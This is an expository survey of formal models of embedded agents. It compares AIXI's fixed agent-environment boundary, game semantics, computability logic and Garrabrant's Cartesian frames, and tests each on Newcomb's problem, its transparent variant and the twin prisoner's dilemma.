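# Interaction games as models of agents embedded in, and predicted by, their environments

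## Agents inside the world they act on, and three test problems

An embedded agent is part of its own environment. It is made of the same material as everything around it, and the environment can change it, copy it or predict what it will do. This is true of every person and every running computer program. Most mathematical theories of rational choice, however, describe an agent that is outside its world and interacts with it only through fixed inputs and outputs. Programming-language theory has exact ways to describe a system that exchanges moves with its surroundings. One of them is game semantics, which treats a program as a strategy in a game. Judging how much of an embedded agent such descriptions can express requires knowing what the outside view leaves out.

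### The fixed boundary

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes the standard model, in which an agent and its environment interact in cycles. In cycle *k*, the agent's policy *p* determines its action *yₖ* from the history of earlier actions and perceptions. The environment's function *q* then determines the agent's next perception *xₖ* from that history and the new action. Each perception includes a numerical reward, and the agent's task is to maximize the sum of its rewards.

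When the agent *p* and the environment *q* are both computable, Hutter models them as two Turing machines (idealised computers that read and write on tapes). They share two one-way tapes. On one, *p* writes its actions for *q* to read, and on the other, *q* writes *p*'s perceptions. Each machine does its own calculations on what Hutter calls "mutually inaccessible work tapes". The shared tapes form the boundary, which includes both the division between agent and environment and the signals that may cross it.

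If the agent knows *q*, the best policy is the *p* that collects the most reward with *q* held fixed. If it does not know *q*, Hutter has it average over all computable environments, with a weight that halves for each extra bit in the length of the environment's program. The resulting agent, AIXI, is uncomputable, but it remains a common reference point, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats it as the upper bound on a formal measure of intelligence.

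This picture rests on three assumptions. First, the environment cannot read or alter the agent's internal workings, because *q* has no access to the tape on which *p* works. Second, running the agent uses up nothing in its world. Hutter initially assumes unlimited computing resources, and even his time-limited variant, whose computation time grows exponentially with the length of the programs it considers, has no such effect, because the next cycle waits until it has finished. Third, the environment depends on the agent only through its actions. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) states explicitly that, beyond the actions, the environment "has no other information about the agent".

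The third assumption rules out a predictor, a part of the environment whose behaviour depends on what the agent will do. Suppose *q* has to fill a box before the agent makes its first move. At that point there is no history, so *q* does the same thing whichever policy it faces. Putting a perfect copy of the agent's program inside *q* does not help, because Hutter compares policies by varying *p* while holding *q* fixed, which also fixes the copy. Letting *q* fill the box after reading the action produces the right payoffs, but then the action causes the contents of the box and *q* no longer predicts anything. *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (2020) concludes more generally that an environment of this type cannot exploit any understanding of the agent, and finds this hard to reconcile with agents that live in the world.

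### What fails for an embedded agent

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) contrast two agents, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, can hold in his head every game he might be playing, and never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to influence. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei and AIXI "dualistic" and list four ways Emmy differs from them: she has no well-defined input and output channels, she is smaller than her environment, she can reason about and improve herself, and she is made of parts similar to those of everything else.

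Each difference creates a problem for Emmy that Alexei doesn't have. Alexei can treat the game as a function from button presses to pixels and look for the best input. Emmy has no such function, since her action is one more fact about the environment and only one action ever takes place, so it is unclear what "the best of the alternatives" refers to. A Bayesian reasoner learns by starting from a collection of possible worlds and discarding those that the evidence contradicts, but Emmy is too small to store even one complete world. Because she can improve herself, she needs a way to make sure that her changes preserve her goals. She is also made of parts, and some of them may start to work against her.

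Demski and Garrabrant warn against treating the four as separate. An environment much larger than the agent may well contain other copies of it, and then the input and output channels are no longer well defined.

AIXI is a clear example of the size problem. It considers only environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, and AIXI itself is not in that class. As *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out, a world that contains a second AIXI is therefore not one the first can consider.

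Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, looked for a proof that AIXI fails as an embedded agent. In a short post with the same title, Wyeth (2025) wrote that he could not find a solid one. The two therefore studied the most direct repair, a variant they call joint AIXI, which predicts its own actions by the same rules as its perceptions, using one probability distribution over the interleaved sequence of both.

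Their simple test world repeats each action back to the agent as its next perception. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some infinite sequence of actions, joint AIXI never properly learns this. The probability it gives to the perceptions that occur falls towards zero, whereas for ordinary AIXI that probability stays above a fixed positive number. They also show that joint AIXI does learn to predict every deterministic environment, whatever the actions, if its distribution, which leaves some probability unassigned, is rescaled at each step to sum to one.

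The negative result is weaker than it may sound, because it requires an adversary to pick an uncomputable sequence of actions for Joint AIXI, a variant of AIXI. Joint AIXI might never choose such actions, and Wyeth and Hutter leave open how it behaves when it chooses its own. They prefer another repair, which allows environments that can consult a "reflective oracle", a device that answers questions about the programs that use it. With such oracles, *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) solves the problem of giving each player in a game beliefs that do not rule out what the other players do. The agent still has unbounded computing power, so this approach assumes that thinking uses no resources.

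### Physical embedding and prediction

Discussions of embedded agents often don't distinguish between being physically part of the world and being predicted by it. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), for example, lists spying, manipulation and damage by the environment side by side. Damage is a result of physical embedding. The world can alter the agent or take it apart without anyone predicting what the agent will do. Hutter mentions a robot whose battery runs flat before it has had time to learn that it must recharge. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, go much further and define intelligence for an agent that the environment computes, can modify, and limits in time and space, which doesn't require prediction either.

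An agent can also be predicted without any physical interference. If a program runs on sealed hardware but its source code is public, anyone can run a copy to find out what it will do, but nobody can touch the original. The flat battery violates Hutter's assumption that the environment does not interfere with the agent's workings, while the public program violates his assumption that the environment depends on the agent only through its actions. A formalism may handle one violation but not the other. The test problems below are all about prediction. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) explicitly limits interference in the first problem. The predictor may examine a participant, but may not do significant damage or alter the participant's thinking beyond minor effects such as boredom.

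### Causal and logical dependence

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses calculators to explain what links a prediction to the action it predicts. If a scribe watches a calculator and writes down whatever it displays, her note depends causally on the calculator, since a physical process runs from the display to her hand. If two calculators on opposite sides of the globe both compute 6288 + 1048, both display 7336. Anyone who has seen one display can be fairly sure of the other, although no signal passes between them. This is logical dependence, because both results depend on the same mathematical fact.

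Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the calculators' agreement doesn't depend on the human history they share, since a calculator built on the far side of the universe by aliens who discovered arithmetic independently would also show 7336. They also distinguish logical dependence from coincidence. If both calculators happen to be pink, we can't infer what colour one would have been if the other had been green. Their term "subjunctive dependence" covers both the scribe and the distant calculators.

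Yudkowsky and Soares concede that this notion has a weakness. Asking what would happen if a calculation had come out differently means supposing something impossible, such as a different sum for 6288 + 1048. Statisticians have methods for inferring causes from observation and experiment, but no comparable method exists for logical dependence, so Yudkowsky and Soares have to take the pattern of dependence as given.

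### The three problems

In Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969, an agent faces a transparent box that holds a thousand dollars and an opaque box that holds either a million or nothing. It may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing, and has left that box empty otherwise. In units of a thousand dollars, the agent receives:

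| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent one-boxes | 1000 | 0 |
| Agent two-boxes | 1001 | 1 |

Di Lavore and Román (2023), in *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories*, use the same four numbers.

The transparent variant keeps the payoffs but lets the agent see what is in the second box before it chooses. The predictor fills the box exactly when it expects that the agent would one-box *on seeing the box full*. Against a perfect predictor, an agent with that disposition finds a full box and receives 1000. An agent that would take both boxes on seeing a full one finds the box empty, and gets 1 if it then takes both boxes or 0 if it takes only the empty one. The rule is conditional on a full box because of contrary agents, which two-box when the box is full and one-box when it is empty. If the contents had to match whatever the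 agent does after seeing them, such an agent would make every prediction false.

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two copies of one program each choose to cooperate or defect, without communicating. If both cooperate, each receives 1000, and if both defect, each receives 1. If only one defects, it receives 1001 and the other receives nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares use these payoffs, given here in thousands. For either player, they match the table above, with the twin in the predictor's place. Two deterministic copies with the same input must make the same move, so either both receive 1000 or both receive 1. Copies that toss independent coins could make different moves, but if each cooperates with probability *c*, each has an expected payoff of 1 + 999*c*, so a program that always cooperates still does best.

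### Three decision theories and their verdicts

An agent that follows causal decision theory chooses the action with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the action does not cause. It two-boxes in both versions of Newcomb's problem and defects against the twin.

An agent that follows evidential decision theory chooses the action with the highest expected payoff conditional on its being taken, which is the action that would be the best news. It one-boxes in the ordinary problem and cooperates with the twin, but it two-boxes in the transparent variant because it already knows what the box contains.

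Under functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed, an agent chooses the best output for its decision function, assuming that everything that depends on that output would change with it. Agents that follow the theory one-box in both versions of Newcomb's problem and cooperate with the twin.

Suppose the predictor is right with probability *R*, whichever choice the agent makes. The expected payoff is then 1000*R* conditional on one-boxing and 1001 − 1000*R* conditional on two-boxing, so evidential decision theory recommends one-boxing when *R* exceeds 0.5005. At 99 per cent accuracy, the payoffs are 990 and 11. A causal reasoner instead assigns a probability *f* to the box being full, which the choice cannot affect, and compares 1000*f* for one-boxing with 1000*f* + 1 for two-boxing, so two-boxing is better by 1 for every value of *f*. In the transparent variant, a functional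 reasoner who sees a full box still counts the cases in which a different decision function would have found it empty, and again gets roughly 990 for one-boxing and 11 for two-boxing.

The theories' supporters still disagree about which theory is better. Yudkowsky and Soares score a theory by how much its followers earn on average, and causal decision theorists answer that Newcomb's problem rewards irrational people. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, blames part of the deadlock on authors who call one theory better than another without defining what it means for a theory to perform well.

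Neal, who defends causal decision theory, thinks the trouble is that people argue about the problem without saying how the predictor works. A predictor that relies on statistical patterns in people can be accurate enough for the theories to conflict, and he argues that one should take both boxes in that case. He thinks near-perfect accuracy would require the predictor to simulate the participant's thoughts. The participant then couldn't tell whether they were the original or the simulation. Since the simulation's choice determines what goes into the box, causal decision theory would then recommend taking only that box.

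## Programs as strategies played against their surroundings

In Hutter's model, an agent and an environment take turns, and the aim is to measure how well the agent does. Game semantics uses the same turn-taking to define a program's meaning as the set of exchanges the program could have with whatever runs it. Earlier theories mostly modelled a program as a function from inputs to outputs. That suits a program that computes square roots, but Abramsky (2017), in *Intensionality, Definability and Computation*, points out that people run browsers and operating systems for their behaviour, which no function describes adequately.

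The system under study is called Player, and its environment is called Opponent. When the system is part of a program, Opponent stands for the rest of the code, known as its context. The logician Paul Lorenzen used dialogues of this kind around 1960 to explain proofs, and computer scientists adapted them to programming languages in the early 1990s. The basic games have no payoffs, and in *The far side of the cube*, Ghica (2019) warns against reading much into the names, since nobody opposes anything, and suggests that "Popeye" and "Olive" would do as well.

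### Moves, plays and strategies

In *Semantics of Interaction*, Abramsky (2018) defines a game by a set of moves, a label assigning each move to Player or Opponent, and a set of legal plays. In a legal play, Opponent starts and the two sides alternate. Every initial segment of a legal play must also be legal. In the game for a truth value, Opponent can ask for the value, and Player can answer "true" or "false". The legal plays are the empty play, the question alone, and the question followed by either answer. The game for a natural number has the same form, with one answer for each number.

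A strategy is a set of legal plays that end with Player's reply, together with the empty play. If it contains a play, it also contains that play without its last two moves, and it never contains two plays that differ only in the final reply. Player therefore has at most one reply in any position, and may have none. The truth-value game has exactly three strategies: answer "true", answer "false", or never answer. Never answering represents a program that runs forever.

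A program that adds one to its input plays on two boards, one for the input and one for the output. This is the run in which the input is 3:

| | Input board | Output board |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent | | asks for the output |
| Player | asks for the input | |
| Opponent | answers 3 | |
| Player | | answers 4 |

Player answers questions on the output board and asks them on the input board. The program's strategy contains this play, the matching play for every other number, and the shorter plays they begin with.

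Plays record more than a table of inputs and outputs. Ghica's example is the program *x* + *x*. Player asks for *x*, receives *m*, asks for *x* again, receives *n*, and answers *m* + *n*. The two numbers can differ because evaluating *x* may have side effects, such as advancing a counter. A program that evaluates *x* once and doubles it gives the same result whenever *x* has a fixed value, but it has a different strategy.

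### Composition and copycat

Connecting two programs means running their strategies against each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Games, Full Abstraction and Full Completeness* (2017) works through two copies of the add-one program, with the output of the inner copy wired to the input of the outer one. With the input 3, the run goes as follows:

1. Opponent asks the outer program for its output.
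2. The outer program asks for its input. On the inner program's output board, this same move is Opponent's opening question.
3. The inner program asks for its input, and this question goes to the outside.
4. Opponent answers 3.
5. The inner program answers 4, which the outer program receives as Opponent's answer on its input board.
6. The outer program answers 5.

Steps 2 and 5 are moves between the two programs. Deleting them leaves two questions, then the answers 3 and 5. These remaining steps form a play of a program that adds two.

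Let σ be a strategy with input board *A* and output board *B*, and let τ be one with input board *B* and output board *C*. Their interaction is the set of all sequences of moves in *A*, *B* and *C* that belong to σ when one ignores *C* and to τ when one ignores *A*. Deleting the moves in *B* from these sequences gives the composite strategy. Abramsky calls this "parallel composition plus hiding". He also shows that each visible play comes from exactly one hidden exchange, so anyone who knows both strategies can reconstruct the hidden moves from the visible ones.

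The hidden exchange may never end, leaving the composite without a reply, even if both strategies always have a reply of their own. Suppose σ supplies an endless stream of 0s, and τ asks for one bit after another until it receives a 1. Each always has a next move, but the outside Opponent never gets an answer. To prevent this, Abramsky specifies which infinite plays count as wins for Player, and admits only strategies that always reply and win every infinite play they can produce. This excludes τ, which loses the infinite play in which the stream keeps supplying bits and τ never answers. He proves that composing admitted strategies always produces another admitted strategy.

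The copycat strategy works for every game. Abramsky explains it with a way of beating a chess grandmaster. You play Black against Nigel Short and White against Garry Kasparov. When Short makes his opening move, you make it against Kasparov, and you then play Kasparov's reply against Short. If you keep doing this, you play the same game from both sides, so you win on one of the boards unless the game is a draw. Since copycat only relays moves, composing any strategy with it leaves that strategy unchanged, just as adding zero leaves a number unchanged.

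### Linear logic as a way to build games

Jean-Yves Girard introduced linear logic in 1987. Its formulas behave like resources that a proof uses up, and its connectives correspond to ways of building games from smaller ones (*Linear Logic*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2006).

The tensor *A* ⊗ *B* puts two games side by side, and only Opponent can switch between them. At the start it is Opponent's turn in both games, and after Opponent moves in one, it is Player's turn only in that game. Linear implication, *A* ⊸ *B*, uses the same two games but exchanges the roles in *A*. After Opponent's opening move in *B*, it is Player's turn in both games, so only Player can switch. The add-one program is a strategy on ℕ ⊸ ℕ, where ℕ is the game for a number. In *A* & *B*, Opponent's first move selects one of the games, and play continues only in that game.

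Negating a game swaps the players' roles, so negating it twice restores the original game. In Abramsky's version, Opponent always starts, a restriction he accepts to avoid technical problems. A swap on its own would produce a game that Player starts, so in his games the swap appears only to the left of ⊸.

Each of these games can be played only once. Similarly, having one dollar does not imply having two, since someone with one dollar can buy an apple or an orange but not both. The function *x* + *x* uses its input twice, so it is not a strategy on ℕ ⊸ ℕ, where the input board closes after one answer. The operator "!" removes this restriction by turning *A* into !*A*, a game that can be opened any number of times, including zero. An ordinary function from *A* to *B* is a strategy on !*A* ⊸ *B*.

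None of these papers applies the connectives to decision problems, but the definitions determine how Newcomb's problem can be modelled. Let Choice be a game in which Opponent asks for a decision and Player answers "one box" or "both". The agent is a strategy on Choice, and the rest of the world is a strategy on Choice ⊸ ℕ that takes the decision and returns a payoff. This world can ask the agent only once, so like Hutter's environment it must fill the box either without consulting the agent or after learning the action. A world that asks once to predict the decision and again to let the agent choose must instead be a strategy on !Choice ⊸ ℕ.

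In the transparent variant, the agent is a strategy on Choice & Choice, with one board for a full box and one for an empty box. The strategy includes a reply on each board, so it contains the disposition that the predictor's rule depends on, although a single play shows only one reply.

### Innocence and memory

As defined so far, a strategy may use the whole history of a play. Most real programs cannot, and the restrictions on what they can use match features of programming languages. The best known restriction, innocence, is defined for plays in which every move except an opening one points back to the earlier move it responds to, as an answer points to its question.

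Curien (2022), in *Game semantics and friends*, defines Player's view of a play, which can be found by reading backwards from the latest move. The reader keeps each Player move and steps to the move before it. The reader also keeps each Opponent move, but then jumps to the Player move it points to and drops everything in between. The reading stops at an opening move. A strategy is innocent if its reply depends only on this view.

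Suppose Player is a program that takes a function *f* on truth values as its argument. Opponent asks for the result, and Player calls *f*. Opponent, who also plays the part of *f*, may answer "true" at once, or may first ask for the argument of *f*, receive "true", and then answer "true". In the second case, the answer points back to Player's call, so Player's view omits the exchange about the argument. The view is therefore the same in both cases, and an innocent Player must reply in the same way. A program with a memory cell can react differently by supplying an argument whose evaluation changes the cell and checking the cell afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a similar example to explain why strategies that break innocence can model storage.

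If Opponent opens the game a second time and makes the same moves, an innocent Player gives the same replies, because the view starts afresh at each opening move. A Player with memory might reply differently, which matters if the first opening was a prediction of the second.

A separate condition, well-bracketing, requires each answer to go to the latest question that is still open. Jumps and exceptions violate it. Combining the two conditions gives four kinds of language:

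| | Well-bracketed | Not well-bracketed |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent | purely functional | functional with jumps |
| Not innocent | functional with local memory | functional with both |

For PCF, a small functional language, two groups of researchers proved that every finite strategy satisfying both conditions is the strategy of some program. This was the main step towards "full abstraction", an exact fit between a mathematical model and observable behaviour. *Estimation of the length of interactions in arena game semantics* describes a wider class of "visible" strategies that loosely corresponds to functional programs with memory cells for simple data.

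### A machine against any environment

In a model of PCF, Player and Opponent are both programs. In *A Survey of Computability Logic*, Japaridze (2016) replaces Player with Machine, which must follow an algorithm, and Opponent with Environment, which may do anything. He suggests thinking of Environment as a capricious user, the blind forces of nature or the devil. Every run has a winner, and whoever makes the first illegal move loses. A problem is computable if some machine wins against every possible behaviour of Environment. In the add-one problem, Machine wins if it answers an input with the next number and loses if it answers wrongly or stays silent. Machine also wins if no input arrives, because it has nothing to answer.

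Computability logic's connectives resemble those of linear logic, but it accepts some formulas that linear logic rejects. Every game can now be negated, because either side may start. Both sides may even be free to move at the same time. Strict alternation suits sequential programs better than concurrent ones, and *Asynchronous games* (2007) describes other work on games in which one side can make several moves in a row.

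Once turns are no longer fixed, a player might win just by being faster. Japaridze therefore considers only "static" games, in which postponing one's own moves never turns a win into a loss. This reintroduces Hutter's assumption that thinking uses up nothing in the world, and it excludes cases such as a robot that has to plug itself in before its battery dies.

Japaridze's survey does not discuss predictors, but its definition of winning can be applied to Newcomb's problem. Environment first fills the opaque box or leaves it empty, and Machine then takes one box or both. Both sides can see all moves in this logic, so keeping the box opaque means considering only machines that ignore its contents. Machine must win against every possible environment, whether or not it predicts Machine's choice correctly, so one-boxing guarantees only 0 and two-boxing guarantees 1. If winning means receiving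 at least 1, only two-boxing wins. If it means receiving at least 1000, neither choice wins.

Making wrong predictions illegal doesn't help, because the rule ends up forbidding the agent to contradict the predictor. Filling the box is a legal move, since Machine may still take one box. If Machine then takes both, it has made the first illegal move and loses.

Changing the scoring rule does help. Suppose Machine wins every run in which the prediction was wrong, and when the prediction was right, it wins only if it receives at least 1000. One-boxing then wins against every environment, and two-boxing loses to an environment that leaves the box empty. The modeller has put the link between the choice and the box's contents into the scoring rule by hand.

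Even this fails in the transparent variant. Suppose Environment leaves the box empty and Machine takes both boxes. The predictor was wrong if Machine would have taken only that box had it been full, and right if Machine would still have taken both. A scoring rule can depend only on the run, which is the same in either case, so it must give both cases the same score.

### The boundary in a game

Abramsky explains the boundary between Player and Opponent with an example of three people, Tom, Tim and Tony, talking in a room. Each is the system from his own point of view, so Tom sees Tim and Tony as his environment, while Tim sees Tom and Tony as his. No fact about the room makes one of these descriptions the correct one.

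Interaction games improve on models in which one party is always the agent. They treat both the agent and its surroundings as strategies, so the theory describes the two in the same terms, and a predictor can also be studied as Player. This partly captures Emmy's situation, in which the agent is made of the same material as everything else.

Each point of view still has its own two-player game. If Tim and Tony together are Tom's Opponent, what they say to each other is not a move in Tom's game. Composition briefly involves three parties, two strategies and the outside Opponent, but hiding reduces them to two again. *Innocent strategies as presheaves and interactive equivalences for CCS* (2011) remarks that traditional game semantics never gives these larger games "a proper status".

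Once someone has chosen a point of view, the program's type fixes the boundary. The type ℕ ⊸ ℕ, for example, determines which questions and answers exist and who may make them before play begins. Abramsky's treatment of programs that work for any type relaxes this a little. Player does not know at the start which game is being played, Opponent reveals the board bit by bit, and Player may make only moves that are legal on every board still possible. All these moves still come from one large game fixed in advance, so play can reveal where the boundary is but can't change it.

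Player and Opponent interact only through legal moves. The constant 0 and the expression 7 − 7 have the same strategy, because how a program arrives at its answer is not a move, much as Hutter's environment cannot read the agent's work tape. Opponent also cannot damage Player or rewrite its strategy. A modeller could add a move that means "your battery is flat", but the strategy would then contain replies to that move, and playing it would not change the strategy. Game semantics can therefore represent a report of physical damage more easily than the damage itself.

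What Opponent can learn about Player depends on what Opponent is. Ghica (2018), in *Game Semantics*, says that the context in game semantics is best understood as program text, whereas a related approach, trace semantics, allows an unrestricted computational environment. A context written in an ordinary functional language can call a procedure and use the results. Abramsky distinguishes this from having the procedure's code, which would let the context count the code's symbols or analyse it. Ghica notes that in languages that do let programs inspect code, two programs that behave alike may no longer be interchangeable inside a larger one.

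## Redrawing the boundary: Chu spaces and Cartesian frames

In a game, the program's type fixes the boundary between Player and Opponent before play begins. Scott Garrabrant, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, has developed a theory that lets the modeller choose the boundary. It starts from a set of possible worlds, allows many ways of dividing them into an agent and an environment, and gives rules for moving between these divisions.

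### Frames as matrices

Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, define a Cartesian frame over a set of worlds *W*. It consists of a set *A* of options for the agent, a set *E* of possible states of the environment, and a function from *A* × *E* to *W*, which gives a world *a* · *e* for every option *a* and every state *e*. A finite frame can be drawn as a matrix with a row for each option and a column for each state. Garrabrant (2020), in a talk also called *Cartesian Frames*, uses the example of someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella:

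| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | *ur* | *us* |
| No umbrella | *nr* | *ns* |

The agent here is just a set of options. The definition includes no inputs, outputs or order of events, and a row can stand for one action or a year-long plan. The worlds can be complete histories of the universe or something as coarse as payoffs. Garrabrant and colleagues count rows with the same entries as one option, and treat two frames as equivalent if deleting duplicate rows and columns makes them match.

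Mathematicians already knew this structure as a Chu space. In *Games semantics for linear logic*, Lafont and Streicher (1991) used it for a game with strategies, "co-strategies" for the other side, and a bracket that evaluates one against the other. De Paiva and Pratt (2006), introducing a journal issue on Chu spaces in *Preface*, call this the first paper to relate linear logic and games. Garrabrant's model of agents therefore uses the same mathematics as an early form of game semantics. In 1995, Pratt had also suggested that Chu spaces could explain how Descartes' body and mind interact, with the rows as body, the columns as mind and the matrix as the mechanism between them.

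The connection with later, move-by-move game semantics is much looser. *Games and Full Completeness for Multiplicative Linear Logic* (Abramsky and Jagadeesan, 2013; results first announced in 1992) found "only rudimentary game-theoretic content" in models like Lafont and Streicher's. *Games in the Semantics of Programming Languages* (Jürjens, 2002) says that Lafont and Streicher's model is not intensional, meaning it leaves out how a computation proceeds. For example, the programs *x* + *x* and "double *x*" have different strategies in a game, but their rows are identical if *x* has a fixed value and the worlds record only final answers.

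### Comparing and combining agents

Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate comparisons with a driver who rates three routes in three kinds of weather:

| | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Country road | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Before she discovers the country road, her frame has only the first two rows. There is a morphism from this smaller frame to the larger one. A morphism from (*A*, *E*, ·) to (*B*, *F*, ⋆) is a function *g* from *A* to *B* together with a function *h* from *F* to *E*, such that *a* · *h*(*f*) = *g*(*a*) ⋆ *f* for every *a* and *f*. In other words, option *a* in environment *h*(*f*) must produce the same world as option *g*(*a*) in environment *f*. Here *g* sends each route to the same route in the larger frame, and *h* sends each kind of weather to itself. There is no morphism from the larger frame to the smaller one, because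 the smaller matrix has no 6 to match the country road. Garrabrant reads a morphism as showing that the second agent is at least as strong as the first.

The dual of a frame is its transpose, which swaps the agent and the environment. In the umbrella example, the rows then represent the possible weather and the columns represent the person's options. Any frame can be transposed, so either a predictor or the person it predicts can be treated as the agent.

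The sum of two frames gives an agent the options of both. The environment must then have a state ready for either choice. Suppose one frame offers only driving, in rain or dry weather, and another offers only a train, which may be punctual or late. Their sum has two rows and four columns:

| | Rain, punctual | Rain, late | Dry, punctual | Dry, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive | slow drive | slow drive | fast drive | fast drive |
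| Train | punctual ride | late ride | punctual ride | late ride |

The tensor combines two agents into a team, which chooses an option for each member. The team's environments are the morphisms from the first member's frame to the dual of the second's. This guarantees that starting from either member's view gives the same world. *Multiplicative Operations on Cartesian Frames*, one of Garrabrant's posts on the theory, tests the definition on Jack, Kate and Luke, who vote on whether to have a party. The tensor of Jack and Kate has four rows for their joint votes and two columns for Luke's vote.

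The same definition applies directly to the twin prisoner's dilemma. Write each world as two letters, with the first twin's move first:

| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| First cooperates | CC | CD |
| First defects | DC | DD |

This is the first twin's frame, and the second twin's is its transpose. Only one morphism satisfies the condition, so the team's frame has a single column, containing CC, CD, DC and DD. The team can therefore bring about any of the four outcomes, although deterministic twins can never produce CD or DC.

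If we first remove the impossible worlds and give each twin a one-column frame containing only CC and DD, the tensor of these frames has no environments. More generally, the post proves that if an agent can settle at least one fact either way, the tensor of its frame with itself has no environments, because the "team" could make contradictory choices. Tensor is suitable only for agents that do not overlap. We can model the twins as two independent agents or as a single agent with two bodies, but tensor cannot model them as two agents who always choose alike.

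Coarse worlds also lose information about how agents are related. If *W* records only whether the party takes place, the tensor of Jack's and Kate's frames has six different columns instead of two. In one of them, there is no party even if both vote for it, which is impossible under majority rule. The coarse frames are the same as those for a more unusual voting system with coin tosses and dictators, so the tensor cannot exclude that system's environments. Garrabrant later added versions of sum and tensor from which the modeller can delete such spurious environments by hand.

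A subagent plays a game whose outcome is another agent's choice. There are two basic ways to produce one. A driver who promises not to take the country road keeps the same columns but loses a row, which makes her an "additive" subagent of her earlier self. A "multiplicative" subagent is a member of a team, like the football player in *Additive and Multiplicative Subagents*. Moving the second twin's choice into the environment turns the twins' four-row column back into the first twin's two-by-two matrix. Garrabrant and colleagues call this move externalizing, and its counterpart, moving part of the environment into the agent, internalizing. They prove that every subagent can be obtained by a commitment followed by a division into team members.

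Abramsky's conversation between Tom, Tim and Tony shows why this is useful. Each man's view can be a frame over the same worlds, and so can the joint view of Tim and Tony. The modeller can get from the pair's frame to Tim's or Tony's by externalizing.

### What an agent can control and observe

An agent can ensure a set of worlds *S* if some row lies entirely inside *S*, and can prevent *S* if some row lies entirely outside it. It controls *S* if it can do both. In the umbrella matrix, the agent controls whether it carries an umbrella but not whether it rains. Ensuring *S* is similar to winning in Japaridze's computability logic, where one machine must succeed against every environment.

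Observation is defined by what an agent can make its choices depend on. For *S* to be observable, every pair of options *a₀* and *a₁* must have a matching option *a* that means "if *S*, do *a₀*, otherwise do *a₁*". More exactly, in every column, *a* must give the same world as *a₀* if *a*'s own result is in *S*, and the same world as *a₁* if it is not. The two-row umbrella matrix has no options that depend on the weather. Garrabrant adds them for an agent that knows whether it is raining:

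| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | *ur* | *us* |
| No umbrella | *nr* | *ns* |
| Umbrella only in rain | *ur* | *ns* |
| Umbrella only in sun | *nr* | *us* |

Rain is now observable. Garrabrant then adds a third column, in which a meteor strikes before the agent is born. Every row has the same entry in this column. The agent no longer controls anything, since no row avoids the meteor, but it can still ensure that, if there is no meteor, it carries an umbrella. Frames can therefore include worlds in which the agent never exists.

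Garrabrant proves that if *E* is not empty, no set of worlds is both controllable and observable in the same frame. Suppose *S* is observable and some column *e* contains a world *a₀* · *e* inside *S* and another, *a₁* · *e*, outside it. Observability requires an option *a* that implements "if *S*, do *a₁*, otherwise do *a₀*". If *a* · *e* is in *S*, it must equal *a₁* · *e*, which is outside *S*. If it is outside *S*, it must equal *a₀* · *e*, which is inside. Both cases are contradictory, so each column must lie wholly inside *S* or wholly outside it. But control requires one row inside *S* and another outside, so every column would contain worlds both inside and outside *S*.

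The condition on *E* is needed because an agent with options but no environments vacuously controls and observes everything. A related result covers sets that an agent can observe and ensure, whether or not it can prevent them. If the agent has at least one option, these are exactly the sets that contain every world in the matrix, so they are inevitable.

### Two matrices for Newcomb's problem

Garrabrant and colleagues mention Newcomb's problem only to introduce decision matrices. They give it two columns, one for each possible state of the opaque box. In thousands of dollars, the matrix is:

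| | Box full | Box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | 1000 | 0 |
| Two-box | 1001 | 1 |

Two-boxing yields 1 more than one-boxing in both columns, so it dominates. The agent controls how many boxes it takes but neither controls nor observes what the opaque box contains.

The definition of a frame equally allows a matrix in which the predictor never makes a mistake. One-boxing then always goes with a full box and two-boxing with an empty one, and a single column is enough:

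| | Accurate predictor |
|---|---|
| One-box | 1000 |
| Two-box | 1 |

One-boxing now dominates, and the agent controls whether the box is full.

There is no morphism between these two frames in either direction, so neither agent is a subagent of the other. Committing deletes whole rows, and assuming, the corresponding operation on environments, deletes whole columns. The two combinations that an accurate predictor rules out are in different rows and different columns, so deleting them by committing or assuming would also delete outcomes that have to stay.

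The two-column matrix can be converted to the one-column matrix through a larger frame. Internalizing the prediction gives a frame with four rows and one column, whose agent chooses both the prediction and the action. The one-column matrix results when this agent commits to the two rows in which the prediction is correct. This commitment links the prediction to the choice, and the modeller has to add it because nothing in the original matrix favours those rows over the two in which the predictor is wrong.

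The frame for a fallible predictor can also have two columns, one for a correct prediction and one for a mistake. One-boxing then pays 1000 or 0, and two-boxing pays 1 or 1001, so neither dominates. Frames contain no probabilities, and Garrabrant and colleagues leave adding them to future work. If the prediction has a fixed probability of being correct, whatever the agent does, the expected payoffs are the ones that evidential decision theory compares. If the columns are instead "full" and "empty" and have fixed probabilities, the expected payoffs are the ones that causal decision theory compares. Both calculations use the same four payoffs and hold the column probabilities fixed while the agent changes rows, so the choice of columns determines which theory the calculation follows.

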